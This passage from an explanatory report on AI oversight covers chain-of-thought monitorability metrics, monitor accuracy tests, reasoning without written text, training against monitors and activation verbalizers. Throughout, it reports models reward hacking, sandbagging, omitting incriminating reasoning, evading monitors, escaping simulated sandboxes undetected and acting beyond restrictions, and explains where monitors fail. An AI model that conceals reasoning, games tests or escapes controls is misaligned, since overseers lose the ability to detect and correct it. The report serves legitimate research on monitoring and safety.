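g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly passes, or one minus the false positive rate. Suppose a monitor reads 50 runs with reward hacking and 100 without, and flags 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. Its true positive rate is 0.8 and its true negative rate is 0.9, so its g-mean², the product of the two, is 0.72. A monitor that flagged everything or nothing would score 0, and one that flagged runs by tossing a coin would score about 0.25.

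The metric gives the two rates equal importance, so it is better suited to comparing models than to making decisions about deployment. A monitor with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a true negative rate of 0.9 scores 0.855, and so does one with the rates swapped. But the first wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless runs and the second 5 per cent, which is a large difference when nearly all runs are harmless.

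Intervention tests need a correction, because a model may give the hinted answer without using the hint. Yan and Hewitt set out the formula, which they take from OpenAI's work:

share of cases due to the hint = (rate with hint − rate without hint) / rate with hint

If a model gives the hinted answer in 10 per cent of runs without the hint and 40 per cent with it, the share of hinted answers attributable to the hint is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.75. Nobody can tell which runs make up that 75 per cent, so the monitor's corrected true positive rate is 1 if it flags at least 75 per cent of the hinted answers, and 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8 if it flags 60 per cent. The formula multiplies this rate by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one for runs with the hint and one for runs without. If the corrected true positive rate is 0.8 and both true negative rates are 0.9, the score is again 0.72.

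This correction fails when the hint has almost no effect. If the rate rises only from 30 to 31 per cent, the monitor gets a full score for flagging about 3 per cent of the hinted answers. Chance can also produce a small rise, and OpenAI's original method kept every question on which the observed effect was positive. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) fixed this in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. They run each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, use 60 per cent of the runs to decide whether the intervention has a real effect, and compute the score from the rest.

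The fix overturned a worrying result from the sandbagging test. Late in training, the model sandbagged so rarely that its monitorability score mostly reflected noise. The score had fallen, as it would if the model were learning to hide its reasons. Under the new rule, too few questions qualified after about step 600 for OpenAI to report a score.

### Longer reasoning and stronger monitors

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also found that in almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only the actions and final outputs. Results were generally good, but monitorability was very low in a test of whether the reasoning reveals sycophancy.

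OpenAI trained models of different sizes and compared them at equal ability. The largest used about a hundred times as much computation in initial training as the smallest. A small model that reasons at length can often match a large one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Using the small model this way takes more computation and perhaps slightly lowers ability, drawbacks that OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Since the researchers trained each model only once, some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance. They also found no meaningful loss of monitorability in two large runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers.

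Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", gave monitors more to read and improved their results, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning behind it.

Larger models were usually better monitors, and more reasoning by the monitor also helped. The benefit of extra reasoning grew faster when the monitor could see the agent's chain of thought. METR found a similar pattern using time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human. When the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, agents with long time horizons relative to the monitor's were more likely to finish the side task without being flagged.

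Kezendirane compared a small Llama model with the more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as monitors on the same 60 runs of the order-matching task. Fourteen runs contained an attempt to cheat and 35 were honest failures. One set of instructions listed two forbidden actions, and another defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress.

| Monitor | Instructions | Cheating attempts caught | Honest failures wrongly flagged |
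|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two forbidden actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Any false progress | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two forbidden actions | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Any false progress | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Simple program | Two forbidden actions | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Changing the small model's instructions mostly traded missed cheating for false alarms, while Gemini raised few false alarms under both sets of instructions. The simple program did best, but a good result was to be expected because it checked for the same two actions that defined cheating in the study. More evidence did not always help the language models. When Kezendirane added an automatic summary of every change to the order list and its records, Gemini caught fewer attempts than it had with the plain log.

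Kezendirane then scripted a way to cheat that neither the program nor the instructions mentioned. The agent added orders that nobody had asked for and completed them, which raised the share of completed orders. Gemini usually described this correctly, but it flagged none of the first 5 cases or the 25 new ones. Llama, the small model, flagged all 25 new cases and none of 25 similar honest runs, but its explanations described things that had not happened, such as the agent removing orders from the list. A reviewer who read those explanations would have dismissed Llama's correct flags.

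METR's monitors also tended to identify suspicious actions but judge them acceptable. GPT-4o identified one agent's use of a tool that searches a computer for security weaknesses, but concluded that this could be part of the ordinary job. Clearer instructions about what an agent may do could help more with such failures than a more capable monitor.

### Why the test cases matter so much

A monitor's miss rate depends on the test cases. In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported miss rates from 0.2 to 23 per cent for the same monitor.

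Even a different mix of test cases can change a monitor's overall miss rate. Suppose a monitor misses 1 per cent of blatant cases and 30 per cent of subtle ones. If one test case in ten is subtle, it misses 3.9 per cent overall. If half are subtle, the same monitor misses 15.5 per cent. Neither figure shows how it would do in real use unless someone knows how much real misbehaviour is subtle.

Long transcripts can be harder to monitor. Martin and Roger (2026) found that leading models used as monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when those actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. METR found no convincing link between the length of an agent's ordinary job and how easily the agent got past the monitors. However, it tested only six ordinary jobs, which would take a person between about two minutes and eight hours, and it suspects that six were too few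 to show a link.

A monitor's performance also depends on how the misbehaviour arose. Models seldom misbehave unprompted, so researchers often have to ask them to. Kezendirane cites Li and colleagues (2026), who found that monitors trained on reward hacking requested in a prompt often failed on reward hacking that a model had learned in training. Yan and Hewitt see a related problem in tests that use hints. The model's reasoning often mentions the hint, so a monitor can succeed by matching words in the reasoning to words in the prompt.

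Most of METR's agents also made little effort to avoid suspicion, and nobody had trained them for this kind of task, so catching 80 per cent of them is weak evidence that a monitor would catch agents with more practice. OpenAI says that its own test scenarios may be unrealistic and that a model may recognise them as tests. Monitors also become harder to evaluate as models behave better, because there are fewer real cases of misbehaviour to test them on.

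The labels used to score a monitor can also be wrong. Suppose a researcher sets a limit on a program's length that seems impossible to meet, and labels every program that meets it as cheating. If a model finds a legitimate solution that is short enough, a monitor that correctly accepts it gets a worse score. Stronger models are more likely to find such solutions, so a fair test may become unfair over time.

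An operator can get a more useful estimate by testing the monitor on the tasks its agents do and separating the results by type of misbehaviour and transcript length. OpenAI did part of this after pausing internal use of its long-running model. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. But OpenAI already knew about these failures and had used them to design the safeguards.

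### What text and actions can establish

Investigators can use a reliable log to prove that an agent did something forbidden. People could tell that OpenAI's model had published its results on GitHub, pause its work and restrict its access without having to find a circuit. If the agent also wrote that it was trying to get around a restriction, investigators have good evidence of its purpose, even if they don't know how the network computed it.

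A monitor can use a model's written reasoning even if it is incomplete. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the reasoning. The researchers therefore measure whether a monitor can predict the behaviour that matters. They consider full faithfulness, meaning a complete match between the written reasoning and the computation, too strict a requirement and perhaps impossible to measure.

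Establishing that nothing went wrong is much harder. Suppose five serious incidents had occurred among the runs that OpenAI monitored. If the monitor missed 20 per cent of such incidents, independently of one another, the chance of missing all five would be about 1 in 3,000, but if it missed 90 per cent, the chance would be 59 per cent. The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor is good at catching that kind of incident, and OpenAI had no real examples to test it on. Once reviewers have removed the false alarms, the number of detected cases is a minimum for the number that occurred.

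A monitor also can't flag what leaves no trace in the material it reads. GPT-5, serving as METR's monitor, mostly failed on runs in which the agent could do nearly all of the side task in its hidden reasoning and had to write down only a few words or a number. Showing the monitor that reasoning solves this unless the model does the work in its activations or leaves the relevant part out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

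## When written reasoning stops showing what the model computes

GPT-6 Astra tends to leave incriminating details out of its written reasoning. This is a problem for OpenAI, which relies on that reasoning to find out why its models act as they do. The argument for relying on it starts from the fact that a transformer can compute only so much before it has to write something down. But this limit applies in fewer cases than it first appears to, and the models of 2026 can compute much more before they reach it.

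### Why long computations pass through text

The best-known version of the argument is in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several competing AI companies and research groups wrote in 2025. Inside a transformer, information can't move from a later layer back to an earlier one, so the model can get a late result back to the first layer only by writing it out as a token.

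A model with 32 layers, such as Gaperon, can therefore pass a result through at most 32 layers before it writes a token, however long the prompt is. If it writes 100 tokens before answering, the chain can be about 3,200 layers long. In a treasure hunt where each clue gives the location of the next, and following one clue takes one layer, the model could follow 32 clues in its activations alone. To reach the fortieth, it would have to write down a location along the way, which a monitor could also read.

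Korbak and colleagues conclude that on hard enough tasks a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. They add that the worst things a model might do, such as copying its own weights out of a company unnoticed, probably take long planning, so part of the plan should appear in the text.

### Where the argument gives way

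The depth limit applies to the standard transformer, and developers can change the design. Researchers have built experimental models that reason in vectors instead of words and might not need to write any reasoning. In a milder change, called recurrent depth, the model runs the text through the same layers more than once before choosing a token. With two passes, the model in the treasure hunt could follow 64 clues without writing anything.

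In September 2026 the news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which alarmed several safety researchers (Mowshowitz, *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in its current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, long chains of steps still have to pass through Astra's text. Later models may differ, and the experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether architectures that reason in vectors will become dominant.

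Nobody can tell from a model's fixed number of layers which tasks need written reasoning. A problem that takes a person half an hour may take a model few sequential steps if it can do much of the work in parallel or recall a result that the person would have to derive. Evaluators therefore have to measure what each model can do without written reasoning.

The premise about danger is uncertain too. Korbak and colleagues think it likely holds for sabotage and other acts that require planning ahead and avoiding detection. They expect other dangerous actions to need little reasoning, especially as people give agents more high-stakes work. An agent with access to a company's backups could delete them with one command.

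The text might also become unreadable. Language models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do, but reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not reward them for staying legible. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier research in which such training made models drift from ordinary English.

Mowshowitz objects that even a model that has to write out its reasoning, and does so in plain English, can leave out the part a monitor is looking for. Someone plotting a revolution could still use a notebook that the secret police read, by writing down train times and the price of eggs and never mentioning the revolution. Korbak and colleagues concede that the visible reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the activations. In the treasure hunt, a monitor could read each location but not the model's plan for the treasure.

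### Reasoning a model must write, and reasoning it tends to write

Models caught misbehaving have written things like "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", but it's unclear how often they needed to. An agent hardly has to write "I am cheating" to delete a failing test. If it does, the monitor is relying on what Korbak and colleagues call a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. More training can change that propensity even if the architecture stays the same.

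The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of health questions in which OpenAI altered the prompts in a way that shifted Astra's answers. Astra's written reasoning didn't mention the alteration and gave what looked like an independent rationale. On these questions, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even when both models reasoned at length.

A clean transcript is stronger evidence when the model needs written reasoning to do the task. If a model can't sabotage a system without writing out pages of reasoning, and its transcript contains no trace of that reasoning, it probably didn't try. If it could have worked out the sabotage in its activations, the same transcript is only weak evidence that it didn't try. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring can then create a false sense of safety.

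### Faithful accounts and informative ones

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. This suggests that reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to monitor it.

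METR replied later that year, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, that copying a hinted answer takes almost no computation, so the models could do it without writing about it. When METR used hints that the models had to work through, their written reasoning nearly always included that work.

Chen and colleagues wanted the text to be faithful to the computation, while METR wanted it to be informative enough to reveal what the model did. Suppose a model cheats in half of its runs, and mentions a workaround in 80 per cent of the cheating runs and 10 per cent of the honest ones. In one cheating run out of five, the text leaves out the most important thing the model did. But a run that mentions a workaround has an 89 per cent chance of being a cheating run (0.40 / 0.45), compared with 18 per cent (0.10 / 0.55) for a run that doesn't. If mentions were equally common in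 both kinds of run, both figures would be 50 per cent and the text would be useless to the monitor.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) calls this last case a lack of Shannon information, because the reasoning adds nothing to what the prompt already reveals about the model's behaviour. No monitor can make up for that. The paper separates this case from two other failures, one where the information is present but hard to understand and one where it is clear but the monitor misjudges it.

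Some of Astra's results fall between these categories. In coding tasks with impossible constraints, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code modularisation. OpenAI doesn't think this has to be deliberate concealment, but it means a monitor often has to work out for itself that Astra bypassed the constraint.

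*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easy-to-run check in which a general-purpose language model rates reasoning for legibility and coverage, meaning how fully the reasoning sets out the steps to the answer. This could help a developer notice that reasoning is becoming terse or garbled. It would help less with the health questions, where a fluent rationale that looks complete could score well and still omit what really influenced the answer.

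### GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI ran its monitorability tests on both models, with Sol as the monitor, and compared them at equal lengths of reasoning. When the monitor saw only the reasoning, Astra scored lower at most lengths, though the gap narrowed as reasoning got longer. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence, and more often wrote almost nothing.

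An operator gets whatever length of reasoning the model produces, so comparing the models at equal lengths understates the change for the operator. At the same medium effort setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every test.

When the monitor saw only actions and outputs, it did better on Astra than on Sol. This was only partly a real improvement. Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them, but in one test where both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, Astra scored better because it hid them more clumsily. When the monitor saw everything, Astra was still harder to monitor at most lengths.

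OpenAI and UK AISI also measured two abilities that could make monitoring harder. OpenAI tested how well models can control their reasoning text, using a suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. UK AISI tested how well models solve competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. It measures this ability by the time a person would need for problems that the model gets right half of the time.

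| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the instruction in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed the instruction (UK AISI's test) | 48% | 93% |
| Human time for problems solved without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

A model may be able to control what its reasoning text says without being able to hide a computation in it. OpenAI asked Astra which official people knew as the "masked man on the white horse", and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly, but the question needed only recall. When OpenAI gave it a physics problem and told it to alternate capital and small letters, Astra wrote out its calculation in that style, and the calculation was still readable. When OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to evade its monitors, Astra succeeded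 more often, mainly on tasks that needed little written reasoning.

That makes the jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes the more worrying result, because it enlarges the set of tasks that need little writing. UK AISI cautions that Astra may have seen similar problems in training, but a separate estimate makes it less likely that this explains the whole jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, a rough estimate because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. Astra clearly improved on tasks with a series of dependent steps, including chains of look-ups much like the treasure hunt. The paper's authors had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

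OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Mowshowitz objects that part of OpenAI's evidence about Astra's alignment comes from monitoring its written reasoning, which has become less informative. Fewer flags could mean that a model misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour is harder to see.

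### The UK's December results

In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), Astra scored about 40 minutes without written reasoning, while no model tested before it had exceeded about 6. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning on request, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use without being asked.

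UK AISI tested whether a monitor that checked models' actions but not their reasoning could catch them escaping from simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all runs.

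The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Action monitoring and reasoning monitoring may therefore both be worse at catching short, simple acts, which leave little evidence in the actions or the written reasoning.

### Disagreement about the cause

OpenAI's November study of the model lifecycle, by Pachocki and colleagues, looked for causes of reduced monitorability, using the same two abilities, unwritten reasoning and control over the written reasoning, as stand-ins. Models that predicted text more accurately after initial training (those with lower perplexity) reasoned better without writing. Some architecture changes also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase control. The study calls these stand-ins imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their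 reasoning as developers scale them up.

The perplexity finding is the hardest to act on, because the purpose of initial training is to predict text accurately. A developer could more easily give up an architectural change or a source of training data.

The role of reinforcement learning is less clear. In March 2026, OpenAI considered models' reasoning generally easy to monitor, and Mowshowitz notes that its research at the time linked more reinforcement learning with models having less control over their written reasoning. In Astra, however, that control increased during reinforcement learning. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Pachocki gives several reasons. Models have become better at reasoning without words and at manipulating their own reasoning. They also mix their reasoning with messages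 to people, other AI systems and tools. Trainers have to supervise many of those messages, which has blurred the boundary around the unsupervised reasoning.

Mowshowitz doubts that greater ability fully explains Astra's score without written reasoning. Mowshowitz would have expected 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general abilities, and suspects that something else in the design or training changed. That would be better news than greater ability alone, since OpenAI might be able to reverse the change.

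### How training on a monitor's verdict spoils the signal

Written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour partly because developers usually reward only the final answer in reinforcement learning, so the reasoning changes only when that helps produce the answer. It can therefore contain an intention that developers would have penalised in the output. Korbak and colleagues compare reasoning to activations, which training also shapes only indirectly.

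Suppose a developer penalises the reasoning as well. A coding model earns 1 point when its program passes the tests and loses 1 point when a monitor flags its reasoning. Honest attempts pass 30 per cent of the time and are never flagged, while cheating always passes. The monitor flags 90 per cent of the runs in which the model cheats and writes about it, but only 20 per cent of those in which it cheats without writing about it. The average rewards are 0.3 for honest work, 0.1 for open cheating and 0.8 for unmentioned cheating. Training strengthens whatever earns the most, so the flags would become rarer while the cheating continued. Without the penalty, both kinds of cheating would earn 1 point, and the model would gain nothing by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning.

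If the monitor also caught 90 per cent of the quiet cheating, honest work would earn the most reward and the penalty would work. The penalty backfires when some version of the bad behaviour gets past the monitor, and a long training run gives the model many chances to come across one. Baker and colleagues, whose coding monitors had worked well in 2025, found that agents under strong pressure from such a penalty kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

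A penalty based on a probe could fail in the same way, because training could move the information out of the direction the probe measures without changing the behaviour. This might be easier than with text, since a probe is a simple formula and the training software can calculate exactly which changes to the activations would lower its score. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitors of both kinds, so the company has to keep both signals out of the reward.

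It is difficult to keep training from shaping the written reasoning, because it can also do so indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may change how the reasoning looks. If people who rate answers can see the reasoning, they may favour tidy reasoning. A developer who uses a monitor to find and fix flawed training tasks, then trains again, may end up selecting for cheating that the monitor missed.

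OpenAI discovered in 2026 that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. A small amount of accidental grading apparently need not make written reasoning useless for monitoring, but nobody knows how much would.

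### Keeping reasoning readable, or reading the activations

Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If a model's reasoning became opaque later in training, a company might go back to an earlier version. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a developer might pass up a slightly more capable algorithm that would make the reasoning much less legible. Both leave room for exceptions, because supervising the reasoning directly might make a model safer enough to justify some loss of monitorability.

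A company that gives up the better algorithm may fall behind competitors that don't. OpenAI has said it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but Mowshowitz criticises the commitment as vague.

Developers can also train for readable reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that an objective aimed at monitorability improved it both in models whose reasoning had deteriorated and in models whose reasoning had not. The paper does not establish how well the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts at evasion. Many experts interviewed by Taylor and colleagues thought this general kind of training could become central to oversight, but they disagreed about whether it would carry over from training to real use.

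The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts argued in 2026 that no such effort can put all of a model's computation into words. A model performs a large computation on the prompt before it writes its first token. If that computation has already settled the answer, any reasoning the model then writes is an after-the-fact explanation. Every later token requires another full pass through the layers. In Gaperon, each pass produces about 131,000 values in the residual stream at that position alone, but only one token of text. Potts, who works on interpretability, concludes that monitors will have to read internal states. He admits that this conclusion is convenient for him and has little confidence that the existing tools will be enough.

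Supporters of readable reasoning can accept most of this, because they only need the text to show enough of the computation to expose serious misbehaviour. That may still be realistic for a long plan. Potts's argument is much harder to answer for misbehaviour that fits into a single pass, such as deliberately choosing the wrong option in a multiple-choice test, because preserving the text better can't help if the model never needed it. But the internal methods also fail. Attribution graphs explain only a minority of prompts, and deception probes flag actors rehearsing their lines. Newer tools that turn activations into words are still unproven as a replacement.

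*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) treats written and unwritten reasoning separately. It recommends that developers preserve readable reasoning, or train a second model to translate whatever replaces it, and also test which dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, would have to show that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. This is harder to show now that the best models can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing, up from about 6.

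## AI models that put activations into words

When GPT-6 Astra solves a half-hour mathematics problem without writing anything, the steps are somewhere in its activations. A probe could check them for one property chosen in advance, and an attribution graph could trace a single token after hours of work. An activation verbalizer would be more convenient, because it takes an activation and returns a sentence.

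In the crudest version, which needs no training, a researcher inserts an activation from one prompt into a second prompt and lets the same model continue. Models can sometimes describe the inserted activation, but they weren't trained to read one as if it were a word. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a model to read activations. As Barez and colleagues describe it, a commercial language model first writes prompts that give an assistant some attribute, such as talking like a pirate, along with questions and answers about that attribute. The researchers run the target model on each prompt and record its activations. They then fine-tune a second model to give the right answer when it receives an activation and a question.

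### Asking an activation oracle

Researchers had tested LatentQA mostly on questions similar to those in its training data. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained LatentQA models on more varied data and tested them on less familiar problems. In one problem, based on the game Taboo, the target model gives hints about a secret word but has been fine-tuned never to write it.

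The researchers send the target model a prompt, such as a request for a hint, and record its activations at a layer halfway through the network. They then write a second prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer number, a placeholder token for each recorded activation, and a question such as "What is the secret word?" After the oracle's second layer has processed this prompt, software adds one recorded activation to the oracle's own vector at each placeholder:

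new vector = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's vector, v is the recorded activation, and the bars stand for length. Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by |h| makes it as long as h. If h is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and v is (0, 20), the software adds (0, 5) and the new vector is (3, 9). Activations from different layers are therefore added at a similar strength, but the oracle can't use any information in the length of v. The rest of the oracle's layers run as usual, and it writes its answer one token at a time without ever receiving the target model's text.

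The oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of additional weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained those weights on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about an assistant's instructions, taken from the LatentQA work;
- seven existing classification datasets, rewritten as yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?";
- passages of up to 20 tokens, for which the oracle has to predict the neighbouring tokens from the passage's activations.

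The prediction task needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from ordinary text. Adding each kind of data generally improved the results. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took only ten hours on a single high-end chip.

### Secrets the target model never wrote

None of the training activations came from a model with a secret, so the Taboo game tested whether the oracle could generalise. The oracle named the secret word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier white-box method. Another target model received instructions in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and followed them without revealing what they were. The oracle scored 59 per cent on this task, and the best earlier white-box method scored 52 per cent. Researchers had tuned the earlier methods' pipelines for each task, while the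 oracle needed one question, though Karvonen and colleagues wrote two for each task and reported the better one, which they chose on separate prompts.

Black-box methods, which don't use activations, were harder to beat. The most successful one starts the user's message with words like "The secret is" and lets the target model finish it. The oracles matched or beat the black-box methods on two of the three secret-keeping tasks and did worse on the third. The researchers also tested whether the oracle could identify what training had changed in six models, some of which had learned to give risky financial advice. It scored about 2 out of 5, level with a specialised white-box method and slightly ahead of the black-box ones. Karvonen and colleagues add that simple prompting works well for some everyday problems, such as detecting when a model has made something up.

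### Training on the round trip

Most of an oracle's question-and-answer training depends on answers that researchers already know, but nobody knows the correct answers for most of what a model represents. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. If an investigator asks whether the model represents the user as a Russian speaker, an oracle can guess "yes" without finding anything in the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

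A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to compute the original activation. Training adjusts both models to reduce the reconstruction error:

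loss = average of |h − R(z)|²

Here h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of |h − average h|²

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation's squared distance from that average is 0.5. If the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.325, the FVE is 1 − 0.325 / 0.5 = 0.35. If training lowers the error to 0.15, the FVE rises to 0.7.

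The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The loss doesn't require those descriptions to be readable, only usable by the reconstructor, so some runs in early experiments produced garbled text while the FVE went up.

Both models therefore get a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, while penalising drift too far from the style of the summaries.

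Readable text could still contain a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

The Anthropic team tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the couplet about the carrot, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned its rhyme in advance. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break.

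With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The change worked as intended about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common. Some of the other lines were odd. One ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier research had found the planning.

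Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the vector may simply have made that word more likely. To avoid this problem, a second experiment used a system prompt that told Opus 4.6 even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

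Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that it shows less, because the vector carries the content of the edit and the model may react as it would to a prompt that said even numbers were penalised. The original state could then be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of answer. The experiment was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

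### A mistake in the training data

In the most convincing case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and nobody could explain why. In one transcript the model replied in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In transcripts where the model switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the descriptions also referred to that language early on and almost never to others.

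The model seemed to persistently represent the user's real first language as something other than English. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data. Anyone with access to the data could check this evidence without relying on the verbalizer's accuracy.

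### Measuring suspicion of a test

Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't mention. For each transcript, the researchers use an NLA to describe the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response, and count the model as aware if any description refers to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this method flagged 16 per cent of transcripts in a test of destructive coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The method flagged 26 per cent of transcripts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1 per cent of real conversations on Claude.ai.

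Nobody can check these figures against the model's actual state, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they changed in the expected direction. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences could be chance. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness also changed the measurements as expected.

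The percentages mean little on their own because they depend on how many tokens were sampled. If each token in a response independently had a 0.6 per cent chance of producing a description that mentioned a test, sampling 50 tokens would flag the transcript 26 per cent of the time, and sampling 200 would flag it 70 per cent of the time. In the blackmail test, where Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, the NLA found awareness of being tested less often than Claude openly expressed it.

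Šekrst and Geld also point out that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" or "this is formatted like a benchmark" would pass the same checks. The measurements track something that differs between tests and real use, but the verbalizer supplies the word "belief".

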